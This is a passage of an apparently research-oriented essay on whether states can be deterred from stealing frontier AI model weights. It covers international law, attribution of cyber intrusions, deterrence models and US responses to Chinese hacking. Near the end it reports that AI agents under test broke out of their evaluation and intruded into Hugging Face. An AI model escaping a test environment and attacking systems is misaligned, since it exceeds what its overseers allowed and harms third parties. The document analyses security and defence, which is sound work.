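
A state that has been spied on can always respond with acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as sanctions and expulsions, which lawyers call retorsion. Countermeasures are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling another state's servers or suspending a treaty obligation, and they are lawful only in response to a breach of international law by that state. If copying the weights broke no rule, a government that disabled the thief's servers in return could itself be in breach.

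Under the African Union's or France's definition of sovereignty, the copying could justify countermeasures, subject to conditions. The victim must normally call on the other state to stop and make amends, and give notice unless the matter is urgent. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end once the other state complies. International courts tend to require "clear and convincing evidence" of the facts, according to CCDCOE's scenario, and a government that acts on an unfounded accusation may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. The African Union's definition would let a victim claim a breach, but the Union has reserved its view on whether countermeasures are legal at all.

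*Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* argues that countermeasures are typically unavailable because the spying may be over by the time the victim can confidently say who did it. This could also happen with weight theft, since the intruders can leave as soon as they have the file. The paper calls retorsion relatively weak.

A state that breaks international law owes reparation, and the victim may use countermeasures to obtain it. Reparation for stolen weights could include deleting the copy, in which case the victim could continue its countermeasures until the thief did so. Countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, but the Tallinn experts did not think this ruled out deleting data. On that view, a government might lawfully break into the thief's servers to erase the weights. But it could never be sure that it had erased every copy, so it would not know when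 its right to respond had ended.

Allies would have less freedom to respond than the victim state. Estonia thinks states can take countermeasures on behalf of an injured state, but France rejects this and Canada finds too little state practice to support it. Austria accepts it only for duties owed to the whole international community, such as the ban on genocide. It may also be unclear which state is the victim. Sovereignty protects the computers on a state's territory, whoever owns them, so if another state stole an American company's weights from a French data centre, the claim would appear to belong to France. On France's own view, the United States could not then take countermeasures on France's behalf.

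Losing the right to countermeasures may matter less to the victim than this suggests, because some forms of retorsion could be harsher than a proportionate countermeasure. Cutting off a country's supply of advanced chips, for example, could hurt it far more than disabling a few servers. Kurosaki replies that sanctions and indictments punish the theft after the fact without protecting the asset, and that each ally imposes them under its own law. Without a shared finding that the theft was unlawful, he argues, allies lack the legal basis for any collective response beyond retorsion. In the first section's inequality, the law limits the types of loss (L) a government can threaten, but the size of that loss probably depends more on the government's willingness to act.

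### Why copying weights is not a use of force

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Governments usually decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. Wrecking a power station over the internet would count, according to Austria's paper. Copying a file injures nobody and breaks nothing, so it falls well short of force. Even an operation that did count as force would not automatically permit an armed reply, because the right of self-defence applies only to an "armed attack", which is a graver use of force.

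France defines the use of force more broadly than most states. The ministry does not rule out calling an operation without physical effects a use of force, according to the text reprinted in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*. It would consider whether the attacker was military, how deeply it penetrated and what it targeted, and gives the example of breaking into military systems to compromise French defence capabilities. If a foreign army hacked a French defence network and took a model that French forces depended on, France could try to argue that this was a use of force. That would be much harder to argue for a theft from a commercial laboratory.

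France also lists "considerable physical or economic damage" among the effects that could turn a cyberattack into an armed attack. The ministry's example is a failure of critical infrastructure that paralyses large parts of the economy. A weight theft leaves the victim's economy working as it did before, though a government that had lost a model worth billions might still cite the economic damage. The ministry also noted in 2019 that no state had ever classified a cyberattack on itself as an armed attack.

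### Whether AI will change the American position

Kurosaki argues that AI is making the American position on sovereignty harder to defend. The United States has avoided endorsing a strict rule because such a rule would constrain its own intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, but it now wants to protect its own AI systems from the same kind of quiet intrusion. He points to several policies. The Biden administration found export controls on advanced model weights necessary for national security and imposed the first ones, though the government rescinded that rule in May 2025. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative whose 24 signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". An executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems.

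In his view, these measures are implicit claims that taking AI assets is wrongful, but the United States has carefully avoided the legal position that would make the claim explicit. He says Washington can no longer put off the choice, though he does not say it must adopt the strict rule.

The tension he describes is real, but the policies prove less than he suggests. Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad, and a government can guard an asset closely without believing that foreign spies break international law when they try to steal it. Every intelligence service protects its own secrets while trying to steal other people's. If the policies were legal claims, the decision to rescind the first one would also count against his argument.

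AI also raises the value of spying. If the United States believed that a rival was close to a decisive breakthrough, it would badly want to look inside that rival's laboratories, and a strict rule against spying would make this unlawful too. Kurosaki says that the American calculation would reverse if Chinese cyber capabilities reached parity, because a more exposed state gains more from protection. That may be right, but the calculation depends on the two countries' relative hacking abilities and on who has the better models, so it could change again.

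A strict rule may provide little protection. China already condemns the theft of important data, and France defines sovereignty strictly, but neither position has stopped the intrusions described above. A strict rule would restrain the United States if its lawyers took it seriously, but it would do much less to restrain a rival that hid and denied its operations. The main gain for Washington would be an agreed legal basis for action with its allies. It might get part of that by declaring the theft of frontier weights unacceptable without changing its view of cyber espionage in general, though this would not make countermeasures lawful.

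### The same theft as a crime in American law

Domestic law is much clearer than international law. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, and expressly covers copying and downloading. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison. The law can apply to people abroad if an act that furthers the crime takes place in the United States. A foreign officer who copied weights from a server in California could therefore commit a serious US crime, even though the operation, in the American view, probably broke no international rule.

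Weights qualify as a trade secret only if their owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret and they are valuable because they are not generally known. A closed model's weights should qualify unless the company guarded them very carelessly, but an open model's weights cannot.

The Act punishes individuals rather than states. A foreign intelligence officer who stays at home will probably never be tried in an American court, but an employee who steals the weights for him can go to prison. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted of taking the company's AI secrets. An insider may well know this risk when a foreign service tries to recruit him, so criminal law makes theft through insiders harder, even if it hardly affects the government that ordered it.

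### How the United States responded to two thefts

In June 2015 the US government disclosed the breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), its human-resources agency. Michael Hayden, the former intelligence chief who used the phrase "honorable espionage work", blamed the US government for failing to protect the records. The Obama administration never formally accused China, which denied responsibility, and announced no sanctions over the theft. That response is consistent with the usual legal view that stealing government records remotely is lawful spying if the computers keep working.

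In an intrusion discovered in December 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to network-management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to get into about nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies. On 15 April 2021 the Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The administration expelled ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission, imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies and barred American financial institutions from buying newly issued Russian government bonds directly from the state. Russia denied responsibility and expelled American diplomats in return.

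All these measures were retorsion, so Washington did not need to claim that the intrusion had broken a rule of sovereignty, and it did not. It is hard to tell how much of the punishment was for SolarWinds, because the same package also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election and for other conduct. Still, the measures show that the United States will sometimes punish espionage that it has no clear basis for calling unlawful. The two thefts look much alike legally, and the United States probably responded differently more because of the breadth of the SolarWinds intrusion, the burden it placed on private companies and the poor state of relations with Russia than because of any legal difference.

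American officials have long distinguished between spying on governments, which they expect and practise, and stealing from companies to benefit a country's own industry, which they condemn. The theft of model weights doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the weights belong to a company but a foreign state might want them for its armed forces or intelligence services. One official could see such a theft as a failure of defence to learn from, like the OPM breach, while another could see it as the robbery of an American business.

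## Whether the theft would be noticed and traced to a state

An official must know that weights were stolen before deciding whether the theft was spying or robbery. Someone has to find the intrusion, establish that the weights left the network, identify the group that took them and connect that group to a government. The last two steps make up technical attribution. A government that wants support from allies, courts or voters also has to accuse the other state publicly and back the accusation with evidence, which is called public attribution.

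The chances of discovery (d) and attribution (a) in the first section's inequality are each the product of the chances that separate steps succeed. If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time when the previous one had, the victim would identify the right state in about 41% of cases.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for clients around the world and publishes yearly figures on how long intruders went unnoticed. The median in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Criminals who want money quickly lower that figure, while the median in espionage cases was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% in 2024, and learned of the break-in from an outside party in the rest.

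Copying a model can take far less than four months. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. A company that monitors its outgoing traffic may notice a transfer of that size. If it doesn't notice, it will probably discover the intrusion long after the weights have left its network.

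In a campaign that Google described in September 2025, intruders stayed even longer, an average of 393 days, inside American law firms, technology companies and software suppliers (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, *Another BRICKSTORM*, 2025). They had hidden a program, which Google calls BRICKSTORM, on network appliances that ordinary security software cannot monitor. Mandiant (2026) links the rise in the overall median length of stay to intrusions of this kind.

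These figures leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovered, so the true times are probably longer. On the other hand, a frontier developer should watch its systems more closely than the average Mandiant client does. Late discovery doesn't rule out punishment, but a thief who expects a year's head start may care less about a later penalty.

### Whether the weights left

The thief takes only a copy, so the evidence of the theft is the records of which account opened the file and how much data left the network. An intruder who logs in with a real employee's password leaves records that look like ordinary work. In several BRICKSTORM cases the intruders did this and downloaded whole collections of the victim's source code. In several others they had already removed their hidden program, and investigators found it only in old backups.

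Many organisations delete activity logs after 90 days. If an investigator arrives on day 393 of an intrusion, the remaining logs cover less than a quarter of it, and the investigator often cannot tell how the intruder got in. A developer could therefore learn that a foreign intelligence service had spent a year in its network and never find out whether it had stolen the weights.

Uncertainty about the loss also weakens the search for the culprit. Rid and Buchanan (2014) write in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that victims investigate roughly in proportion to the damage, and that a company may ignore or only half investigate an intrusion that seems harmless. A frontier developer is unlikely to ignore intruders close to its weights, but it might be slow to tell its government about a loss that it could not confirm and that would alarm its investors.

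Planted secrets can make up for some of the missing records. HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to firms that run AI models for others. Each prompt contained a unique secret, such as a working key to an empty account, and went to only one firm. According to Hackaday (2026), strangers later used some of these keys, which showed that intruders had breached at least three of the firms. A developer could leave similar decoys beside its weights, but it would learn nothing from a decoy until the thief used it.

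A laboratory that finds an intruder can also tell the others what to look for, which matters most when the intruder has left few traces in any one network. *AI Security Priorities* ranks systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports among AI laboratories, industry and government second in importance, after a national deterrence strategy.

### From traces to a group

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technicians ask how the intruders got in, analysts ask what kind of organisation could have run the operation, and senior officials ask who was responsible and why. The answers become less certain with each question, because investigators can establish from logs how an intruder got in but not what he wanted.

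No single kind of evidence is enough. The examples below come from their article.

| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | US prosecutors cited the domain name servers that Chinese military hackers had used | The machines often belong to an innocent third party |
| Tools | The spying program Duqu shared rare code with Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, so researchers concluded that the same people wrote both | Many groups use the same common tools |
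| Working hours | Hackers' control systems went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time | Easy to fake |
| Language | The spying program Careto contained Spanish slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to use | Easy to fake |
| Targets | One spying program searched for the word "NATO" | Several states may want the same information |
| Human and signals intelligence | Intercepted calls or emails among those who ordered the operation | Publishing it can expose the source |

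Mandiant's 2013 report on a group it named APT1 shows how investigators combine such evidence. The group had broken into organisations around the world since at least 2006, and it carelessly reused the same tricks and machines, which let investigators link many of the break-ins. Mandiant watched the intruders log in to their own attack machines 1,905 times, and 97% of these logins came from Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. Their malicious software mostly communicated during business hours in Beijing's time zone. Mandiant traced the activity to four large networks in Shanghai, two of them serving the Pudong district, where Unit 61398 of the Chinese army occupied a 12-storey building.

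Mandiant could not see inside the building, so it had to infer the final link to Unit 61398. It argued that either APT1 was the unit, or another large, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work next door. Mandiant found that the group had taken 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from a single victim over ten months. That is several times the size of the hypothetical model above, if the model is stored at one byte per parameter.

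Investigators can also trace an intrusion to a state by identifying one of the people behind it. In 2014 the security company CrowdStrike linked an intruder's online nickname to a named man and found his photo album, which included pictures of his office. Military hats and a recognisable building in the pictures led the company to the Shanghai headquarters of another Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing because it combines several sources, though they note that other security firms doubt the value of research into individuals.

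The BRICKSTORM investigators have not named a unit, agency or person. They attribute the campaign to a group they label UNC5221 and to closely related clusters with a suspected link to China. Other researchers treat UNC5221 as the same group as Silk Typhoon, a known Chinese operation, but Google currently does not. According to Google's advice to investigators, the intruders mostly worked between 01:00 and 10:00 Universal Time, which is 09:00 to 18:00 in Beijing.

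### From the group to a government

A government may hire a private firm for its hacking, which makes a theft harder to trace to the state. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group behind a scanning platform that the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group had operated for eight years and worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. If a contractor like this stole a model's weights, investigators would still have to find out which client had asked for them, or whether the firm had acted on its own, hoping to find a buyer.

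Evidence from the victim's computers rarely shows which state, if any, was behind an intrusion. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with the computer evidence, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images, which they used to check whether communications equipment had recently been installed at suspected buildings. Together, this evidence persuaded them with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. A company has none of these additional sources, so an AI developer that finds a theft will probably need its government's help to trace it.

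Investigators have also been wrong. In another case from 1998, the United States suspected Iraq of attacking its military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts tend to produce the findings their superiors expect. If American weights were stolen, many of those superiors would expect China to be responsible.

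Still, pessimism about attribution has gone too far. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at it and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. His claim can only cover activity that somebody discovered. The difficulty of stealing weights also narrows the list of suspects, as it did with Stuxnet, which needed equipment and knowledge that few governments had. Only a handful of states could steal from a well-defended laboratory, but many more attackers, including criminals, could steal from a poorly defended one.

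### Why governments keep their proof secret

By 2002, American intelligence agencies had a codename for the group that Mandiant exposed in 2013. They knew a good deal about it but said little publicly, because publishing intelligence can harm the sources and methods behind it. If a government reveals that it has read an officer's emails, for example, the officer will stop writing them. A private company with enough evidence of its own, as Mandiant had, can make the accusation without exposing any agency's secrets.

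Governments that keep their evidence secret are less likely to be believed. Many experts did not believe the US government when it blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony, and Edwards (2017) notes that they remained sceptical until the FBI produced more evidence. Digital records are easy to doubt because anyone with access can copy, alter or delete them. Rid and Buchanan argue that officials are often too cautious about releasing details, because doing so makes an accusation more credible, lets outsiders improve the analysis, and helps others defend themselves.

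China's foreign ministry called the allegations in Mandiant's report "unprofessional", and a government that stole weights would presumably deny it as well. Denial need not weaken deterrence much, because the thief knows what it did and the victim can expel diplomats or impose sanctions based on secret evidence. Public proof matters more when the response needs other countries, because an ally that has to give up trade with the accused state will want to see the evidence. It also matters for countermeasures, which lose their legal basis if the accusation turns out to be wrong.

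Sometimes a victim does not respond at all. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and plans for a Mars orbiter from American networks, in a series of thefts that investigators named Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of retaliation to the difficulty of identifying the attacker. That is probably only part of the explanation, because governments also tolerate spying that they can trace.

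### When several states could have done it

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a formal model to show that doubt about the culprit lowers the expected penalty and makes one state's behaviour depend on another's.

Several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it alone knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all the available evidence, from server locations to the style of the code. The signal can suggest an attack when there was none, miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender decides whom to punish, if anyone.

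The defender gains y from punishing the guilty state and y − 1 from punishing an innocent one, where 1 is the extra harm to the defender from a mistake. It therefore punishes a suspect only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. A government must be 75% sure if the benefit of just punishment is a quarter of that harm, and 90% sure if it is a tenth. Wrongly accusing a nuclear power could do the defender great harm, so the required confidence after a theft of weights might be very high.

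The attacker weighs its gain, x, as a share of what punishment would cost it. It attacks if

x > Σ (πₛ − π₀ₛ) · rₛ

where the sum runs over every signal s that the defender might see. Here πₛ is the probability of that signal if the state attacks, π₀ₛ its probability if nobody does, and rₛ the chance that the defender punishes the state on seeing it. The right-hand side is the extra risk of punishment that the attack creates. The subtraction is there because a false alarm can bring punishment on a state that did nothing.

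One state's attacks can make another's harder to attribute. Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain hacking tool turns up after 80% of state B's attacks and 20% of state A's, and that the defender punishes a state only when at least 75% sure it is responsible. If A and B attack equally often, an attack with the tool has an 80% chance of being B's, so the defender punishes B. If A starts attacking twice as often, that chance falls to 67%, and the defender does nothing. B can then attack almost one and a half times as often as before without the probability reaching 75%.

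*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by Baliga and two colleagues, concludes that it is a mistake to deter rivals one at a time. If the United States watches only China and Russia, other states will attack more, which will make China and Russia less suspect when an attack occurs. The paper begins with the theft of fighter-jet plans from an American contractor. The trail seems to lead to China, but others could easily have made it look that way. A theft of weights would raise the same doubt, and a third country with good hackers and enough chips might count on that doubt to avoid blame.

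Better detection can then lead to more attacks. In one of their examples, Iran faces two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and must be 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks, but some of the evidence it sees could only come from a Saudi attack. It then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Evidence that used to prove Saudi guilt no longer does, so Iran stops retaliating over it and Saudi Arabia attacks more. This makes the evidence against Israel less convincing too. In the end Iran detects more attacks but retaliates against none, and both countries attack whenever they can.

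Greater certainty can also encourage attacks when there is only one suspect. In one example, American investigators see signs of an attack after three-quarters of North Korean attacks and in a quarter of the cases where nothing happened. Given the assumed benefits, North Korea attacks in 25% of its opportunities. The investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that they find after a quarter of its attacks. When they see the usual signs without the code, they now have more reason to suspect a false alarm, so they retaliate less readily, and the attack rate rises to 33%.

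In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks whose source the defender can identify. An AI company would therefore gain more from records that show who opened the weights than from an alarm that shows only that somebody did.

The results assume that attackers have some idea of how good the defender's evidence is; a secret improvement in that evidence never hurts the defender. The model also assumes that the defender wants to punish any attacker it has identified with certainty, but governments have often left spying unpunished even when they knew who was responsible.

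### Testing a suspect model

If the thief offers the stolen model to the public, the developer can question it for evidence of the theft, which it can't do with stolen blueprints. Before a theft, the developer can train its model to give odd answers to a set of secret questions, and later ask any suspicious service those questions. It can also compare the service's ordinary answers with its own model's, or compare the weights directly if the suspect publishes them.

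The thief will probably train the copy further, perhaps to remove its safety measures or adapt it to another language. This changes the model's weights and may erase some of the planted answers, but the test can still work with those that remain. Suppose the developer planted ten answers, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each one by accident. If further training erased seven, the copy would still give three, and an unrelated model would give at least three of the ten only about once in 9,000 trials. Very heavy retraining could erase them all, but it would take more computing power and might damage the abilities that made the model worth stealing. The developer cannot predict how the thief will retrain the copy, or how many planted answers will survive, so failing to find them does not show that a suspect is innocent.

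Similar answers to ordinary questions are weaker evidence of theft, because a company that distilled the model may have a system that answers in much the same way. Secret questions help to distinguish theft from distillation, because a distiller that never asked them would not normally have learned the answers. A match on the secret questions would show that a copy had escaped, but not who took it. A firm that runs stolen weights may have bought them from a criminal or an employee, or received them from its own government.

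None of these tests works if the state keeps its use of the model secret. If an intelligence service runs the copy on its own computers for its own staff, the developer cannot query it. If the service used the model to attack other countries' networks, the traces probably wouldn't show which model it was. In July 2026 an AI-run operation broke into Taiwanese government systems, and Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, could not work out which model had powered it. A state that wants the weights for military or intelligence work has little reason to expose its copy, and these uses worry the victim's government most.

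### Whether AI-run hacking hides the culprit

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons centre, list the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could make deterrence fail (Generous, Cook and Pruet, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, 2025). Lee argues that hackers who use Chinese models attract less attention because Chinese developers, unlike American ones, do not report the criminal misuse of their models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled the volume of their attacks after handing some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models.

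The Taiwanese operation supports this view. According to Lee, up to eight AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little supervision) worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but named no culprit. In another case, an intruder reached Anthropic's Claude Code through other companies' relay services and used it to steal passwords and move through a victim's network. Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers at the security company TrendAI tied that intrusion to a Chinese group only with low confidence.

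Hackers who use AI can also leave a new kind of evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude did most of the hands-on work. The hackers typed their instructions into a service that Anthropic controlled, so the company could read them, while the victims would have had no such record. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. But it published little of the evidence for this, so outsiders had to take the judgment largely on trust, as they often must when governments attribute attacks.

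On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that intruders had attacked it. On 20 July OpenAI found from its records that the intruders were probably its own agents, which had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. The research organisation METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part. An intrusion of that scale into an important AI company could easily have looked like a state operation. Governments that investigate a theft of weights will now have to consider that AI agents may have carried it out without orders from any state. By the logic of Baliga and colleagues, this additional suspect makes each of the others slightly less likely to be blamed.

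OpenAI could solve the case within days because it had run the agents itself. A government that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no developer with a record of what its agents did, and a state planning to steal weights would surely work this way. AI makes attribution easier when the hackers depend on a developer that monitors its customers and reports what it sees, but harder otherwise.

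In November 2026, intruders got into an unclassified network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information. Hackaday, drawing on several news reports, writes that early indicators point to China, but no official has named a culprit or said whether the intruders took any data. Investigators believe the intruders used ARTEX, an AI attack program that the FBI had warned about shortly before. Others use ARTEX too, so its use is weak evidence of who was behind the intrusion.

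The habits of such programs still help defenders discover attacks. The security companies Okta and Permiso tested four AI attack programs, and all four, without instructions, chose the same disposable email service when they needed an account. A burst of registrations from that service is therefore a good warning that someone is using an AI agent to attack a company. But because all the programs share this habit, it doesn't reveal who is using them. If defenders mostly get better at this kind of detection, they will catch more intrusions without knowing who is behind them. Baliga and colleagues found that better detection can weaken deterrence in this situation.

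AI has changed the human side of the operation much less. Someone must still order the theft and pay for it, and engineers must run the stolen model in a data centre that other people build and supply. Any of these people might talk, or use a phone that a foreign intelligence service has tapped. As digital evidence becomes less distinctive, attribution will depend more on informants and intercepted calls, the evidence governments are least willing to show in public.

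## What indictments, sanctions and agreements have achieved against state hackers

Governments sometimes publish evidence against foreign hackers, usually to charge them with a crime. Since 2014 the United States has indicted dozens of people who it says worked for foreign states, imposed sanctions on some of their employers and, with allies, publicly accused their governments. In 2015 it also obtained a promise from China's president. These episodes are the best public evidence of how often a traced intrusion draws a serious response (r in the first section's inequality) and how much that response hurts the thief (L). But most of them concern trade secrets, personal records and government emails, and a state may want a frontier model much more than any of these.

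### Charges against five Chinese officers

An indictment is a formal accusation approved by a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecutors' evidence. On 19 May 2014 the United States announced the indictment of five officers of Unit 61398, the Chinese army unit in Shanghai that Mandiant had identified the year before. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The six American victims were in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries.

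U.S. Steel was fighting trade cases against Chinese steelmakers. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that, shortly before a ruling, a Chinese military officer sent the company's employees deceptive emails, some of which installed malicious software. Three days later, it alleged, another officer took a list of the company's computers, including those that controlled entry to its buildings.

After the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). None of the five has stood trial.

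The arrest of Su Bin that same summer is less famous than the charges against the five officers but may have mattered more. Su, a Chinese businessman in the aerospace trade, had told military hackers in China which files to take on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-35 fighter. Canadian police arrested him at the request of the United States, and he pleaded guilty in March 2016. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, cite later reports that Chinese officials took his arrest more seriously than the charges. One of those reports comes from John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division and so had a stake in the cases' success. The officers could avoid prison by staying in China, but Su was in Canada, which cooperates with American courts.

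### The promise of 2015

In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the property of foreign hackers and of those who profit from their hacking. By late summer newspapers reported that his officials had prepared sanctions against Chinese companies. A week before President Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama said publicly that the measures would significantly strain relations if the two sides did not resolve the matter.

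On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. In November G20 leaders endorsed nearly the same rule at their summit in Turkey.

The promise was not legally binding, and it covered only theft for commercial benefit. A state could steal model weights for its army or intelligence services without breaking it. Passing the weights to one of its companies would break the promise, but the victim would struggle to prove this because it cannot see what the thief does with the copy.

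It is hard to say which measure persuaded Xi. Many Americans credited the indictments. James Lewis, a Washington policy analyst, said two months after the agreement that the indictments had "an amazing effect in China". But the threat of sanctions was more recent and came just before a visit that Xi presumably wanted to go well, and the sanctions would have cost Chinese companies money.

### Did the hacking really fall?

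*Redline Drawn* (June 2016), a study by the security company FireEye of 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, counts 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, of which 182 were in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients and its monitoring of their networks. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, FireEye counted over 70 active break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) adds that only 13 groups broke into American, European or Japanese companies between September 2015 and June 2016, while FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013.

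Reuters reported the fall from 70 to five as a 90% drop and said that China appeared to be keeping its promise, in a story that Fortune carried as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But almost half of the fall had happened by July 2015, two months before China made the promise. FireEye says the decline began in mid-2014.

The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the count includes only break-ins that someone has discovered. FireEye published its study in June 2016, so it had two years to learn of the break-ins of April 2014 but only a few weeks to learn of those of May 2016. The table below roughly corrects for this by assuming that half of all hidden intrusions are discovered within 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage cases in 2025, and that discovery continues at the same rate.

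| Month | Break-ins counted | Share discovered by 20 June 2016 | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | just over 70 | 99% | about 71 |
| July 2015 | 40 | 86% | about 47 |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 | 19% | fewer than 27 |

With this correction, the decline is still 60% or more, but it may have been less than 90%. The correction is probably too strong, because FireEye monitored some clients' networks continuously and would have caught intruders there sooner.

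FireEye's finances suggest that the fall in Chinese hacking was real. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that in 2016 the company cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. A company that sells protection from hackers has no commercial interest in reporting less hacking, although managers might use it to excuse disappointing sales.

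FireEye offers several explanations for the decline. After taking power in late 2012, Xi centralised the army's cyber units and punished officials who used state resources for private ends, which probably stopped some hackers from working for themselves or for companies on the side. Mandiant and others had also exposed Chinese operations in public, and the United States had brought charges and threatened sanctions. FireEye regards the 2015 agreement as one point in a change that was already under way. The May 2014 indictment fits the timing better, since the decline began within weeks of it, but Xi's reforms were also in progress then. Healey and Snyder credit American pressure, which may explain part of the decline, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the reforms in the monthly figures.

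### What exposure did to individual groups

A comparison between groups would separate these causes better than a national total. If the groups that security companies had exposed became less active than unexposed ones over the same months, exposure would be a likely reason, because Xi's reforms affected both. FireEye did not publish its figures in that form, but it describes three groups, which behaved quite differently:

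- One group kept the same tools and servers from mid-2014 to June 2016 and went on breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States.
- Another lost the use of a favourite tool when a report exposed it in late 2014. The group replaced many of its tools, added techniques to avoid detection, and carried on.
- A third seems to have stopped attacking American organisations. It moved on to victims in Taiwan, India and Japan, and used servers it had hacked in the United States as a base.

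Exposure forced the second group to spend time and money, which raises the cost of an operation (C in the inequality), but the group also learned to hide better. A threat from Washington might produce a change of targets like the third group's, though that change harmed other countries.

FireEye saw no coordinated change across the groups, which include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. An order from the top would presumably reach some of them much faster than others.

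### Renewed theft and the APT10 charges

By late 2017 researchers in the United States were reporting more Chinese hacking for trade secrets. Some thought the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that intrusions serving Chinese industrial policy had continued. This finding became part of the justification for the first tariffs in the US-China trade war.

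Prosecutors were cautious at first. In November 2017 they charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with stealing secrets from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. They did not accuse the Chinese state, although outside researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Hinck and Maurer point out that the wording let Beijing deny involvement. Boyusec disbanded within a month.

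On 20 December 2018 prosecutors dropped that caution. They charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong as members of the hacking group APT10, and alleged that the group worked with the MSS. Over twelve years it had broken into managed service providers, firms that run other companies' computer systems, so one break-in could give it access to many customers. The secretaries of state and homeland security used the case to accuse China formally of violating the 2015 agreement. Twelve American allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, publicly condemned China.

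The United States did not impose sanctions alongside the APT10 charges. The Washington Post reported that officials had considered them but that the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had blocked them for fear of upsetting trade talks. *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) observes that by then Washington had used its hacking sanctions against Iran, North Korea and Russia, but never to punish China for stealing companies' secrets. In the next case, American prosecutors allege that hackers directed by the MSS were breaking into American universities to steal COVID-19 research about fourteen months after the APT10 charges.

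### The intelligence officer who travelled

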